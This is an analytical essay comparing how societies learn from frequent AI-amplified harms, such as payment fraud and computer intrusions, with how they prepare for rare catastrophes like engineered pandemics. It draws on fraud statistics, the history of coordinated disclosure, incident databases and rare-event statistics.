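# Learning from frequent AI harms and from one-shot catastrophes

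## The argument that some harms teach and others cannot

Banks and health ministries both have to protect people against harms that artificial intelligence may make worse, but banks have far more experience with theirs. A large bank may see thousands of attempted scams in a week. Its fraud staff can compare the cases, find the point at which customers were deceived, add a check on outgoing payments, and see whether losses fall the next month. No health ministry has ever faced an engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by the deliberate release of a pathogen that people made or altered. Officials know a good deal about natural outbreaks and can rehearse for worse ones, but they have no past engineered pandemic to test a defence against.

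Societies usually get safer through a feedback loop: people notice a harm, explain it, respond to it, and measure what the response did. This seems to work for frequent harms, which happen often enough, and do little enough damage each time, for people to test defences against them. It seems not to work for one-shot catastrophes, which are so rare and severe that learning from the first case would be unacceptable, or there would be no second chance. If so, adjusting to AI as its harms appear may be sensible for scams but reckless for pathogens.

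### Adaptation and restriction

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as changes in society that reduce the harm expected from an AI capability, holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. It contrasts adaptation with "capability-modifying interventions", which limit the AI capabilities people develop or who can use them. A plainer name for these is capability restriction. For example, a developer might decline to build a system with a dangerous ability, train a system to refuse certain requests, or release it only through an interface the developer controls. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

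Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation on the limits of restriction. Training an AI system to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, regulators have to watch more developers, including smaller ones. People can also remove the safeguards from some models or get around them through prompting. Restricting what a model says about virology may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Bernardi and colleagues still regard restriction as crucially important, but they want governments to pursue adaptation as well.

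They sort the possible measures along a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Restriction works on development and diffusion. Adaptation, which they divide into avoidance, defence and remedy, works on the rest. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular employees to get into a company's systems.

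Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details out of reach, and the state can make the threat of punishment credible. Defence lowers the chance that the emails succeed once they arrive. For instance, the company can train its staff, or let very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a successful break-in. If the thief plans to sell an arms manufacturer's designs to a foreign state, the manufacturer can make the stolen files less useful by having planted false documents among the real ones.

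Bernardi and colleagues work through election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, and leave pandemics aside, but the categories carry over easily enough. Avoidance would keep dangerous materials from the attacker, defence would stop a release from infecting people, and remedy would contain and treat the infections that occurred anyway. It is much harder to find out which measures under each heading would work, and for that they propose a cycle with three steps:

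1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify possible adaptive responses and assess them.
3. Put the appropriate responses in place and measure their effectiveness.

The measurements show whether to expand, change or abandon a response, and the cycle starts again. A society with a strong capacity to run this cycle is, in their vocabulary, resilient.

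Societies can adapt reactively, responding to harm as it appears, or proactively, before it appears. Reactive measures such as speed limits and safety campaigns are part of the reason fewer pedestrians now die on British roads. Fewer Britons smoke too, though society took decades to act after the dangers of smoking were common knowledge. As a proactive example, Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA and ARPA-H, the American defence and health research agencies, which funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities had spread. The time available for proactive work is what Helen Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

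The cycle works less well for forecasts than for incidents. Officials can forecast a risk and choose a response before anything has gone wrong, but until the harm occurs they can judge the response's effectiveness only by measuring a substitute for the harm, such as how fast a laboratory identifies a test sample. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some risks may be path-dependent, so that a process left unchecked even for a while does permanent damage. Their example is a labour market disruption that ends in social instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

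### Trial and error, and its limits

This dispute is older than modern AI. Just after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* (Wildavsky, 1979). Nobody could have given such a guarantee for the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them, find the faults and fix them, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

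He built this into a general contrast between two strategies. Anticipation, as Wildavsky, in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, defines it, is control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. A ban on selling certain medical drugs is an example. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have shown themselves, and to bounce back, and here his example is a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases. (Bernardi and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their resilient society also forecasts, which Wildavsky would have counted as anticipation.)

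Wildavsky preferred resilience because it requires less foresight. To anticipate well, a government must know what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky call these requirements "large, often impossibly so" in *Risk and Safety*. Resilience requires general-purpose resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity, that people can use on problems they did not foresee.

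In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky maintains that learning from error is usually the better strategy, but accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The sociologist James F. Short, in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review essay on that book and several others, adds that Wildavsky favours anticipation where people can predict the change well and know well what to do about it. These criteria of scale and knowledge can conflict. An engineered pandemic easily meets the first, but nobody can say when one might come or with which pathogen, so by the second it looks like a case for resilience.

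An earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), explains his reluctance better than either test. Wildavsky and Weiner grant that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, a society would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". But they argue that the disasters that might occur are potentially limitless while few do occur, so a society that prepares for all of them may exhaust the resources it needs for those few. The rule in the 1979 letter is to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and counter the rest as they come. Wildavsky therefore doubted that anyone could pick the right catastrophes in advance, but he never claimed that societies learn well from catastrophes.

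Wildavsky's theory also depends on errors staying small. Short quotes his "rule of sacrifice," which holds that the stability of a whole system depends on risk-taking by its parts. When a firm fails, for example, other firms can learn from it. The rule doesn't help when damage spreads from a part to the whole, as it can with a contagious pathogen. Short makes a related point about the natural environment, where accumulated abuses may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

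The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, took the opposite position for the most extreme harms. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. For such risks, he writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", and a policy of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable. He adds that people have learned to handle dangerous animals, car accidents, earthquakes, world wars and epidemics because these disasters have happened many times. Nobody has lived through an existential disaster, so attitudes and institutions shaped by recurring disasters may be poorly suited to preventing one.

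Bostrom's argument that we can't rely on trial and error, because nobody would get another try, applies to fewer disasters than it may seem to. He counts the Black Death and smallpox among the disasters that humanity endured. His list of existential risks does include a "doomsday virus" with long latency and high mortality, but an engineered pandemic that killed millions and then ended would fall outside his definition, and his argument would not apply to it.

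In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of American regulation, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) regard trial and error as a necessary part of deciding about complex problems, but explain why it is hard to apply to environmental hazards. A single trial may expose billions of people, and some errors last for centuries, as when waste contaminates an underground water supply. Feedback can also be slow, as with the pesticide DDT, where persuasive evidence against it took some twenty-five years to accumulate. And there were more than sixty thousand chemicals to watch in commercial use in the United States when they wrote. Even so, they found that the country had so far escaped catastrophe from its risky civilian technologies. They considered whether this was luck, or whether some of the damage had yet to emerge, but they gave part of the credit to regulators who tested for dangers instead of waiting for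 them.

### The four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Assembled from their positions, it has four premises.

1. To adapt to a harm, a society needs evidence of how the harm happens and which defences work against it.
2. Frequent harms supply that evidence at a bearable cost.
3. One-shot catastrophes do not supply it, because the cases are too few or the first one costs too much.
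4. Nothing else supplies enough of it.

The conclusion is that societies cannot rely on adaptation by experience to protect them from catastrophes.

Wildavsky could accept much of this argument, including the importance of evidence and the value of frequent, survivable errors. Bostrom most clearly supports the claim that people do not learn from catastrophes, at least the most extreme ones. The claim that nothing else supplies enough evidence has been defended much less than the others, yet the conclusion depends on it. Without it, a ministry that has never seen an engineered pandemic might still learn what it needs from other sources.

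Taken at full strength, though, that last claim undermines proactive adaptation as much as reactive adaptation, which may be more than its defenders want. A ministry that stockpiles masks before any attack has to know whether they would help, and the claim implies that no source can provide that knowledge. Someone who wants to keep proactive adaptation has to make the weaker claim that other sources provide enough evidence to choose some defences worth building early, but too little to justify waiting. A government that restricts access to an AI capability also needs evidence, but of a different kind. It needs reason to think that the capability would help an attacker, and it can have that without knowing which mask or vaccine would have worked. The argument therefore tends to favour restriction, although its stated conclusion counts only against relying on experience.

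### Rarity, severity and irreversibility

The phrase "one-shot" covers three properties that need not occur together. A harm may be rare, severe each time it occurs, or irreversible, meaning that society cannot return to anything like its earlier state.

Three Mile Island was a rare accident but not a severe one, at least for public health. Morone and Woodhouse describe it as the worst reactor mishap in the American nuclear industry's history and a financial disaster for the utility that owned the plant. But the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive from natural background sources in a year. Investigators still learned a lot from the accident, which exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design.

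Influenza is severe but not especially rare or irreversible. Epidemics have recurred many times. The 1918 epidemic killed an estimated 675,000 Americans, which according to Wildavsky and Wildavsky is ten times as many as died in the First World War. American life expectancy dipped that year but still rose dramatically over the century.

The extinction of a species, for example, is irreversible but not rare. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99 percent of the species that ever lived on Earth are extinct. Most disappeared without noticeably harming any human society.

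Rarity, severity and irreversibility interfere with learning in different ways. Rarity leaves investigators with few cases, though they might get more by counting related events. Severity leaves them a case to study, but only after terrible harm. Irreversibility leaves people no later occasion to use the lesson. An engineered pandemic is rare, in that none has occurred, and could well be severe, but only the most extreme versions would be irreversible. A country that lost a million people to one could still hold an inquiry and rebuild its defences, and the objection to learning this way is the death toll. With Bostrom's doomsday virus, there might be nobody left to hold the inquiry. The claim that learning from a disaster would do too much harm and the claim that it would be impossible therefore need separate arguments.

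Slow feedback belongs with these properties, although the term "one-shot" does not cover it. Even when a harm is frequent, people may be slow to learn from it. DDT was widely used year after year, yet the evidence against it took a quarter of a century to accumulate.

### What the replies dispute

The best-known replies are that people can get enough evidence from sources other than the catastrophe itself. Some rely on near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last defence. Others rely on small incidents, which caused the same kind of harm as the feared catastrophe on a far smaller scale. Either may become a warning shot if people widely take it as evidence of a larger danger to come. Exercises, in which officials or experts practise decisions in a simulated crisis, require no real event, and neither does the testing that Morone and Woodhouse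 recommend. Bostrom concedes that the impacts of smaller meteors help to quantify the probability of a species-destroying one, though he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. He also describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice when they produced a modified mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but people learned something about engineered viruses from the accident.

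Another reply is that a society can adapt without evidence about the particular harm. If resilience consists of wealth, knowledge and good organisation, a society can build it without knowing what is coming. A rich country with spare hospital beds, for example, is better placed against any pathogen. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, compares resilience with conventional risk analysis and finds them about equally suitable for such threats. Those who regard AI as a normal technology also put much of their trust in resilience.

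One can also question whether a one-shot catastrophe is entirely unprecedented. Once a pathogen is spreading, an engineered pandemic may share much of its course with a natural one. In the causal chain described by Bernardi and colleagues, a health ministry would then have plenty of experience with the later links but none with the deliberate release. Critics who count past cases of each link, rather than of the whole event, therefore dispute the premise that catastrophes supply no evidence.

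The premise about frequent harms is questioned less often, but it has two weak points. First, the history of smoking suggests that people may not learn from such harms as readily as the premise assumes, and Bernardi and colleagues expect AI's part in a harm to be harder to trace than tobacco's part in disease. Second, whether a harm has a "bearable cost" depends on who bears it. Short complains that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms but gives little attention to who gets which. A loss that a bank can bear may ruin the customer who suffers it. These doubts make the cases of the bank and the ministry less different, but they don't make catastrophes any easier to learn from.

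The argument also tacitly assumes that institutions act on evidence once they have it. If governments ignore warnings, or respond and then forget, even many near misses would protect nobody. Wildavsky's complaint about limitless nightmares applies even if we accept the premises and the conclusion, because a ministry with a fixed budget would still face a long list of disasters that have never happened, with no agreed way of choosing among them.

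## How repeated fraud and intrusions lead to better defences

The feedback loop involves noticing a harm, explaining it, responding and measuring the result. When criminals cause the harm, the losses must also fall on an organisation that can act on them, and that organisation has to keep up with attackers who change their methods. Payment fraud and computer intrusion are good examples of how this process works and how it breaks down, because both have gone on for decades and produce many cases.

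### Noticing a scam and finding its cause

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe a scam on two Canadians. An anonymous caller posed as their son's lawyer and used a synthetic copy of the son's voice to ask for legal fees. Parents can discover a fraud like this as soon as they reach their son, but someone who has put savings into a fake investment may go on believing in it for a year or more. Data on 594 investment cases from Refundee, a firm that represents British fraud victims, suggest that the average delay before a report may be as long as 18 months (Frontier Economics, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, 2026). A bank that hears about a scam that late may be studying methods the criminals no longer use.

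Many victims never come forward. In a British survey from January 2025, only half of the people tricked into sending money to a fraudster tried to get it back. American figures are also incomplete. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 453,000 of them concerned online fraud, with reported losses above $17.7 billion. Reported losses from all complaints rose 26 percent to $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true figure at $148.2 billion, more than seven times as much, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That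 estimate builds on the FBI's data, so it depends heavily on assumptions about victims who never complained. The trend is uncertain too, since complaints can rise because more victims report.

AI's role is even harder to establish. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report, and found 22,364 of them with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the total. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists voice clones, fake social profiles and forged identity documents among the methods. The bureau said the number might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. This is plausible, because victims may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. One year of data is also too little to measure how fast AI fraud is growing.

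British banks also can't always tell where a scam began. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), by the banks' trade association UK Finance, says investigators could not establish the origin in 1 percent of cases in 2022. By 2025 this had risen to 11 percent of cases, which accounted for 24 percent of the money lost. The known origins are based on victims' accounts, and victims don't always know where the criminals first found them.

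This ignorance matters more for some defences than for others, so fraud statistics are more useful to banks than to AI developers. A bank can stop a theft by holding a suspicious payment for a day, whether or not the caller's voice was real. A company that sells voice-cloning software can't do much about criminals who use its product until it knows that they used it, and how.

### Making the banks pay

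In authorised push payment fraud, the victim makes a transfer after being deceived about who will receive it or what it is for. British banks already had to refund customers when somebody else used their account, as in an ordinary card theft. For authorised push payment fraud they had only a voluntary code, which many payment firms had not signed. In 2023, firms that had signed refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost this way, and the others refunded 17 percent, according to Frontier Economics. A firm that refunds little has less reason to spend money on preventing the fraud.

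Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. Firms may deduct an excess of up to £100, and they can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Previously, receiving firms, which held the criminals' accounts, generally paid nothing. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

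Frontier Economics, a consultancy the regulator commissioned to evaluate the refund rule, asked 23 firms what they had done since April 2023. Most had improved their monitoring of payments. Many had introduced more specific warnings, or specialist teams who phone customers during a scam and try to talk them out of paying. Firms also looked harder for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and move it on. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said its chief executive had led a review of its controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Firms that already refunded most victims described smaller changes, mostly in how they monitored incoming payments, as one would expect if the cost of refunds drove the changes.

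The regulator originally planned to set the limit on refunds from banks at £415,000, but lowered it to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry objected, according to the British consumer group Which?'s article *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The change seems to have made little difference to most people, since more than 99 percent of refundable claims fall below the lower limit.

A bigger difficulty is that banks control only the last stage of the scam. About 66 percent of cases in 2025 began online and 17 percent by telephone or text, yet UK Finance says banks are the only sector that has to refund customers. Its members would benefit if technology companies paid too, but it has some evidence that these companies could do more. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one major platform in a trial, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. The Payment Systems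 Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the refund policy for December.

### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

The number of cases and the amount of money lost were both higher in 2025, the rule's first full calendar year, than in 2023, the last full year before it. These are UK Finance's totals for authorised push payment fraud, including businesses and international payments:

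| Year | Cases | Lost (£ million) | Returned to victims (£ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 154,614 | 420.7 | 174.7 |
| 2021 | 195,996 | 583.2 | 257.7 |
| 2022 | 207,372 | 485.2 | 285.6 |
| 2023 | 232,427 | 459.7 | 287.3 |
| 2024 | 231,474 | 484.0 | 271.7 |
| 2025 | 248,070 | 576.4 | 354.3 |

Frontier Economics reached almost the opposite conclusion, estimating that losses fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, between the last nine months of 2023 and the rule's first year. The monthly number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700.

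Most of the disagreement comes from how each source dates a scam. UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figures include frauds that began before the rule. Frontier Economics used the date of the payment. It counted losses only where the victim reported the scam within six months, because otherwise the most recent months would have looked too good, and it adjusted for the season, since losses peak every summer. This seems the better way to judge the rule, but it leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report. Investment fraud is the largest category in UK Finance's data, at £221.5 million in 2025, and Frontier Economics accepts that nobody can yet say whether the rule has reduced it. Excluding investment fraud, UK Finance's total rose only slightly, from £351.9 million in 2023 to £354.9 million in 2025.

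Even if losses fell, the rule may not have been the cause. It applied to every firm at once, which left no untouched group for comparison, so Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, and so had the most to lose under the rule, cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23 percent, and some firms made no cut at all. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next whatever they do. But that probably would not explain falls this large on its own, and the interviews also suggest that the rule contributed.

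Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Consumers' losses on international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million. However, these scams were already growing before the rule, and most of them are in the data Frontier Economics used to estimate the overall fall.

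Firms also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all the extra international fraud, and slow scams fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it. That is plausible, but nobody has measured by how much.

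The share of losses that victims recover also depends on the measure. The PSR (2026) reports that they got back 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims, £316 million in the first 18 months. Frontier Economics, which also counted domestic scams that did not qualify, found a rise from 54 to 65 percent. In UK Finance's broader totals, the share returned was 62 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025.

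Some people feared that refunds would make customers careless. The regulator sees no sign of this, noting that firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that they find the standard hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. Only 24 percent of consumers knew the policy existed, which is better evidence, because people are unlikely to become careless over a protection they have never heard of.

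Early figures can mislead too. In its previous annual report, UK Finance said that cases of push payment fraud had fallen by 20 percent in 2024 and credited better detection and growing awareness, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. The table in its 2026 report shows a fall of less than half of one percent for the same year. UK Finance warns that it revises its figures as members correct their data or supply more. Anyone who had judged the banks' defences by the first figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though payment fraud has better data than most harms.

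### More attacks, fewer successes

Total losses are a poor measure of how well defences work. The total loss from any kind of fraud is the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average amount lost in each success. If criminals try more often, the total can rise even while banks reduce both the share that succeed and the average loss.

British banks, for example, stopped a larger share of attempted card fraud by value in 2025 than in 2016. UK Finance publishes the value of the fraud that banks stopped and the value that got through, which together give the value attempted. In 2016 banks stopped £986.0 million and lost £618.1 million, so about 39 percent of attempted fraud by value succeeded. In 2025 they stopped £1,333.3 million and lost £594.9 million, so 31 percent succeeded. Losses fell by only 4 percent because the amount attempted had grown by a fifth. At the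 2016 success rate, the 2025 losses would have been about £743 million.

This comparison assumes that criminals would have attempted just as much fraud against weaker defences, which may be wrong. Thieves may make more attempts because most of them fail, in which case the banks' success caused some of the extra attempts. The banks also have to estimate how much fraud they prevented. However, losses as a share of card spending fell by about a third over the same period, which suggests that the improvement was real.

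But card fraud affected more people. Confirmed cases more than doubled, from 1.82 million in 2016 to 3.78 million in 2025, as criminals took smaller sums from more cards. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. One reason for the fall is the one-time passcode, which the bank sends to a customer's phone to confirm a purchase. Criminals now get past this defence by tricking customers into revealing the codes, but UK Finance believes that it has reduced the amount they take.

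Older defences have often kept working after criminals moved on to other targets. Losses from counterfeit cards have fallen since 2008, when banks were replacing magnetic stripes with chips, and were down to £4.7 million in 2025. Thieves still copy the stripes, but typically use the copies in countries that have yet to adopt the chip. The chip didn't end card fraud, however, and fraud with stolen card details, mostly online, cost £423.5 million in 2025.

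Push-payment fraud has changed in a similar way. In 2020 more than half the losses came from scams that redirected a payment meant for somebody else, such as a house buyer's solicitor. Banks began checking whether the name the customer entered matched the name on the account, and showing warnings during the payment. By 2025 these scams made up less than a quarter of losses. Meanwhile, scams involving fake sellers, investments and romances grew. A name check does little against these because the customer intends to pay that person. Romance scammers also spread the theft over nearly ten payments on average, usually starting small, so that no single payment looks odd.

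AI may speed this up for both criminals and banks. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, counted 62 percent more scam attempts in 2025 across nine British institutions, and writes in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminals use deepfakes to pass identity checks when opening accounts. Its business depends on banks taking the threat seriously, so its figures deserve some caution. Telephone banking losses were the lowest on record in 2025, at £7.9 million, although cloned voices might be expected to do the most damage there. UK Finance gives some of the credit to software that recognises customers' voices, though fewer people now bank by telephone. Voice cloning may still be harmful, but it hasn't yet overwhelmed banks' own voice checks.

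The premise that frequent harms are bearable and supply evidence therefore needs qualifying. Banks do get the evidence, though they learn quickly about methods that victims report and slowly about investment scams. It is less clear that the harm is bearable for the people whose cases supply the evidence. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85 percent of victims of push payment fraud described long-term effects, and a refund doesn't remove the shame or distress. Societies tolerate this partly because the losses are spread among many people, few of whom have any say in the matter.

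### Computer intrusions

Defenders of computer networks learned an early lesson from a "worm", a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988. It spread by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common Unix software, including a program that handled email. It reinfected the same computers more often than Morris had expected, which slowed many of them to a standstill. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

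The worm was easy to notice, and programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere worked out how it operated within days. Distributing the fix was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could not receive the emails that explained it. The worm destroyed no files, but it showed that sites needed a reliable way to share security information, whatever flaw an attacker used. Within weeks, the defence research agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where people could report security problems and get advice.

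Coordinated disclosure grew out of this. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a correction, or "patch", and then they publish the details. CERT's usual policy is to publish after 45 days whether or not a patch is ready, which gives slow companies a reason to hurry. Publication warns users, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

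Defence against known flaws depends a good deal on whether defenders install patches faster than attackers exploit the flaws, and attackers have been gaining for some years. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that the American government lists as under active attack. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide. Patches also can't protect the first victims of a flaw that only the attackers know about.

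The incentives are also worse than in British banking. The company that wrote the faulty software seldom pays for a break-in. A hospital that is broken into has to pay, but it cannot rewrite the software and may be afraid to interrupt its systems to install a patch. Spies who steal documents have good reason to stay hidden, so their victims may not know there was a theft to investigate.

AI gives attackers another way to save time. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that hackers backed by North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT to help them deceive people in defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency. Other investigators found that criminals had used it to write malicious software. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a more automated campaign. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by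 the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company closed the attackers' accounts and told the affected organisations, which it could do because the attackers were using its service. No AI company would have seen them if they had run a model on their own computers.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws and write patches. But a hospital that takes weeks to install a patch gains little from a supplier that can write one in an hour. When installation is the slow step, AI that speeds up the earlier steps will probably help attackers more than defenders.

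### AI incidents that nobody answers for

Banks learn from fraud because they keep records of it and now have to pay for it. For many other AI harms, no organisation has the same records and incentive. The AI Incident Database is an attempt to fill this gap with a public collection of news reports, modelled on the records that helped make flying safer. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents it held in March 2025, along with the 4,743 attached reports, to see who had responded to them.

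Very few incidents in the database had drawn an official public response from the developer or user of the AI system, which is how the database's editors define a response. The editors had marked reports as responses in only 48 incidents, and when Richards and colleagues read the 163 marked reports, only five met that definition. After its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, for instance, Microsoft published an article about learning from the experience. The maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre released an incident report. In all five responses, the company said it intended to learn but did not explain what it had learned or what it would do differently.

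Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45 percent of incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a marked response. Incidents where nobody could identify the developer or the deployer made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the people responding were victims, campaigners and politicians.

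In one of these cases, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents wrote to one another and met with the school, which promised to educate students about such misuse. The police investigated, though they had recovered no images, and the case added to demands for new laws. Richards and colleagues suggest that people organised partly because they had nobody to hold to account. By contrast, victims in the 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes had an obvious company to blame, but still seemed to have little power to hold it to account.

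Who is harmed may also matter. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident with an article, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues rightly treat this evidence as tentative, since there are so few cases.

The database also favours incidents that interest journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it leaves out harms that build up gradually without any single event to report. Most of its sources are in English, and a few editors submitted a large share of the reports. Among the incidents with no known developer or deployer, Richards and colleagues counted 44 attempted or successful scams, nearly all using deepfakes. The whole database holds 962 incidents of every kind, while the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025 alone, so most of what people learn about AI scams must come from elsewhere. Firms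 often fix faults without telling anyone, so a company with no recorded response in the database may still have made changes, but other companies can't learn from changes they never hear about.

Hoffmann wants comprehensive reporting of AI incidents for this reason, but reports alone may not be enough. Airlines learn from crashes because specialist investigators, such as those at the US National Transportation Safety Board, find out what happened and publish it. Richards and colleagues mention one AI case that came close to this, the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher, Carl Macrae, was able to identify 24 separate sources of risk in that crash, from the technology to the way the company was organised, because transport regulators had investigated it and published what they found. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

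## Why rare events give too little evidence to learn from

After a fatal crash, investigators can study what happened. For an engineered pandemic, health ministries have only a long run of years in which none occurred, and those years provide less evidence than most people would guess.

### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose an event has the same chance, p, of happening every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of going n years without it is (1 − p)^n. After n years without the event, statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a quiet period less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

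About 80 years have passed since the Second World War without a deliberate pandemic. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is three divided by 80, so the record is compatible with a rate of 3.75 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one deliberate pandemic in the next ten years would be nearly one in three. Lowering the upper bound to one in a thousand a year would take 3,000 years without a deliberate pandemic.

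Even 80 years may be too long a period to count. Scientists have been able to splice genes only since the early 1970s, so counting only pathogens altered that way leaves about 50 years of data and an upper bound of 6 percent.

The true rate could be far below the upper bound. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For 80 quiet years, the estimate is 1 in 82, or 1.2 percent a year. But using this rule means assuming that every rate from zero to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand, which hardly anyone believes about pandemics. An expert who knows how hard it is to make a dangerous pathogen may have good reasons for a much lower estimate, but those reasons come from biology, and the quiet years add little to them.

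By the same rule, if 30,000 payments go through a bank's new check in one day, and none turns out to be fraudulent once customers have had time to complain, the bank can put the fraud rate below 1 in 10,000. A ministry would need 30,000 years without a pandemic to put the yearly rate of pandemics that low.

### Judging a defence when nothing happens

A ministry also needs to know whether its defences work. Suppose a bank's customers suffer 10,000 scams a year and a new warning halves the number. If the scams are independent, chance typically moves the yearly count up or down by about 100, so a fall of 5,000 would be clear. Even in the first week, the bank would see about 95 scams instead of the expected 190, while chance variation is only about 14. Real scams come in waves, but the bank would still soon notice the fall, even if it was hard to prove the cause, as it was with the British refund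 rule.

Suppose engineered pandemics occur at a rate of 2 percent a year, and a ministry adopts a defence that might cut this to 1 percent. If the defence does nothing, the chance of T years without a pandemic is e^(−0.02T). If it works, the chance is e^(−0.01T). Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, e^(0.01T). This is how many times more probable T years without a pandemic are if the defence works than if it does nothing.

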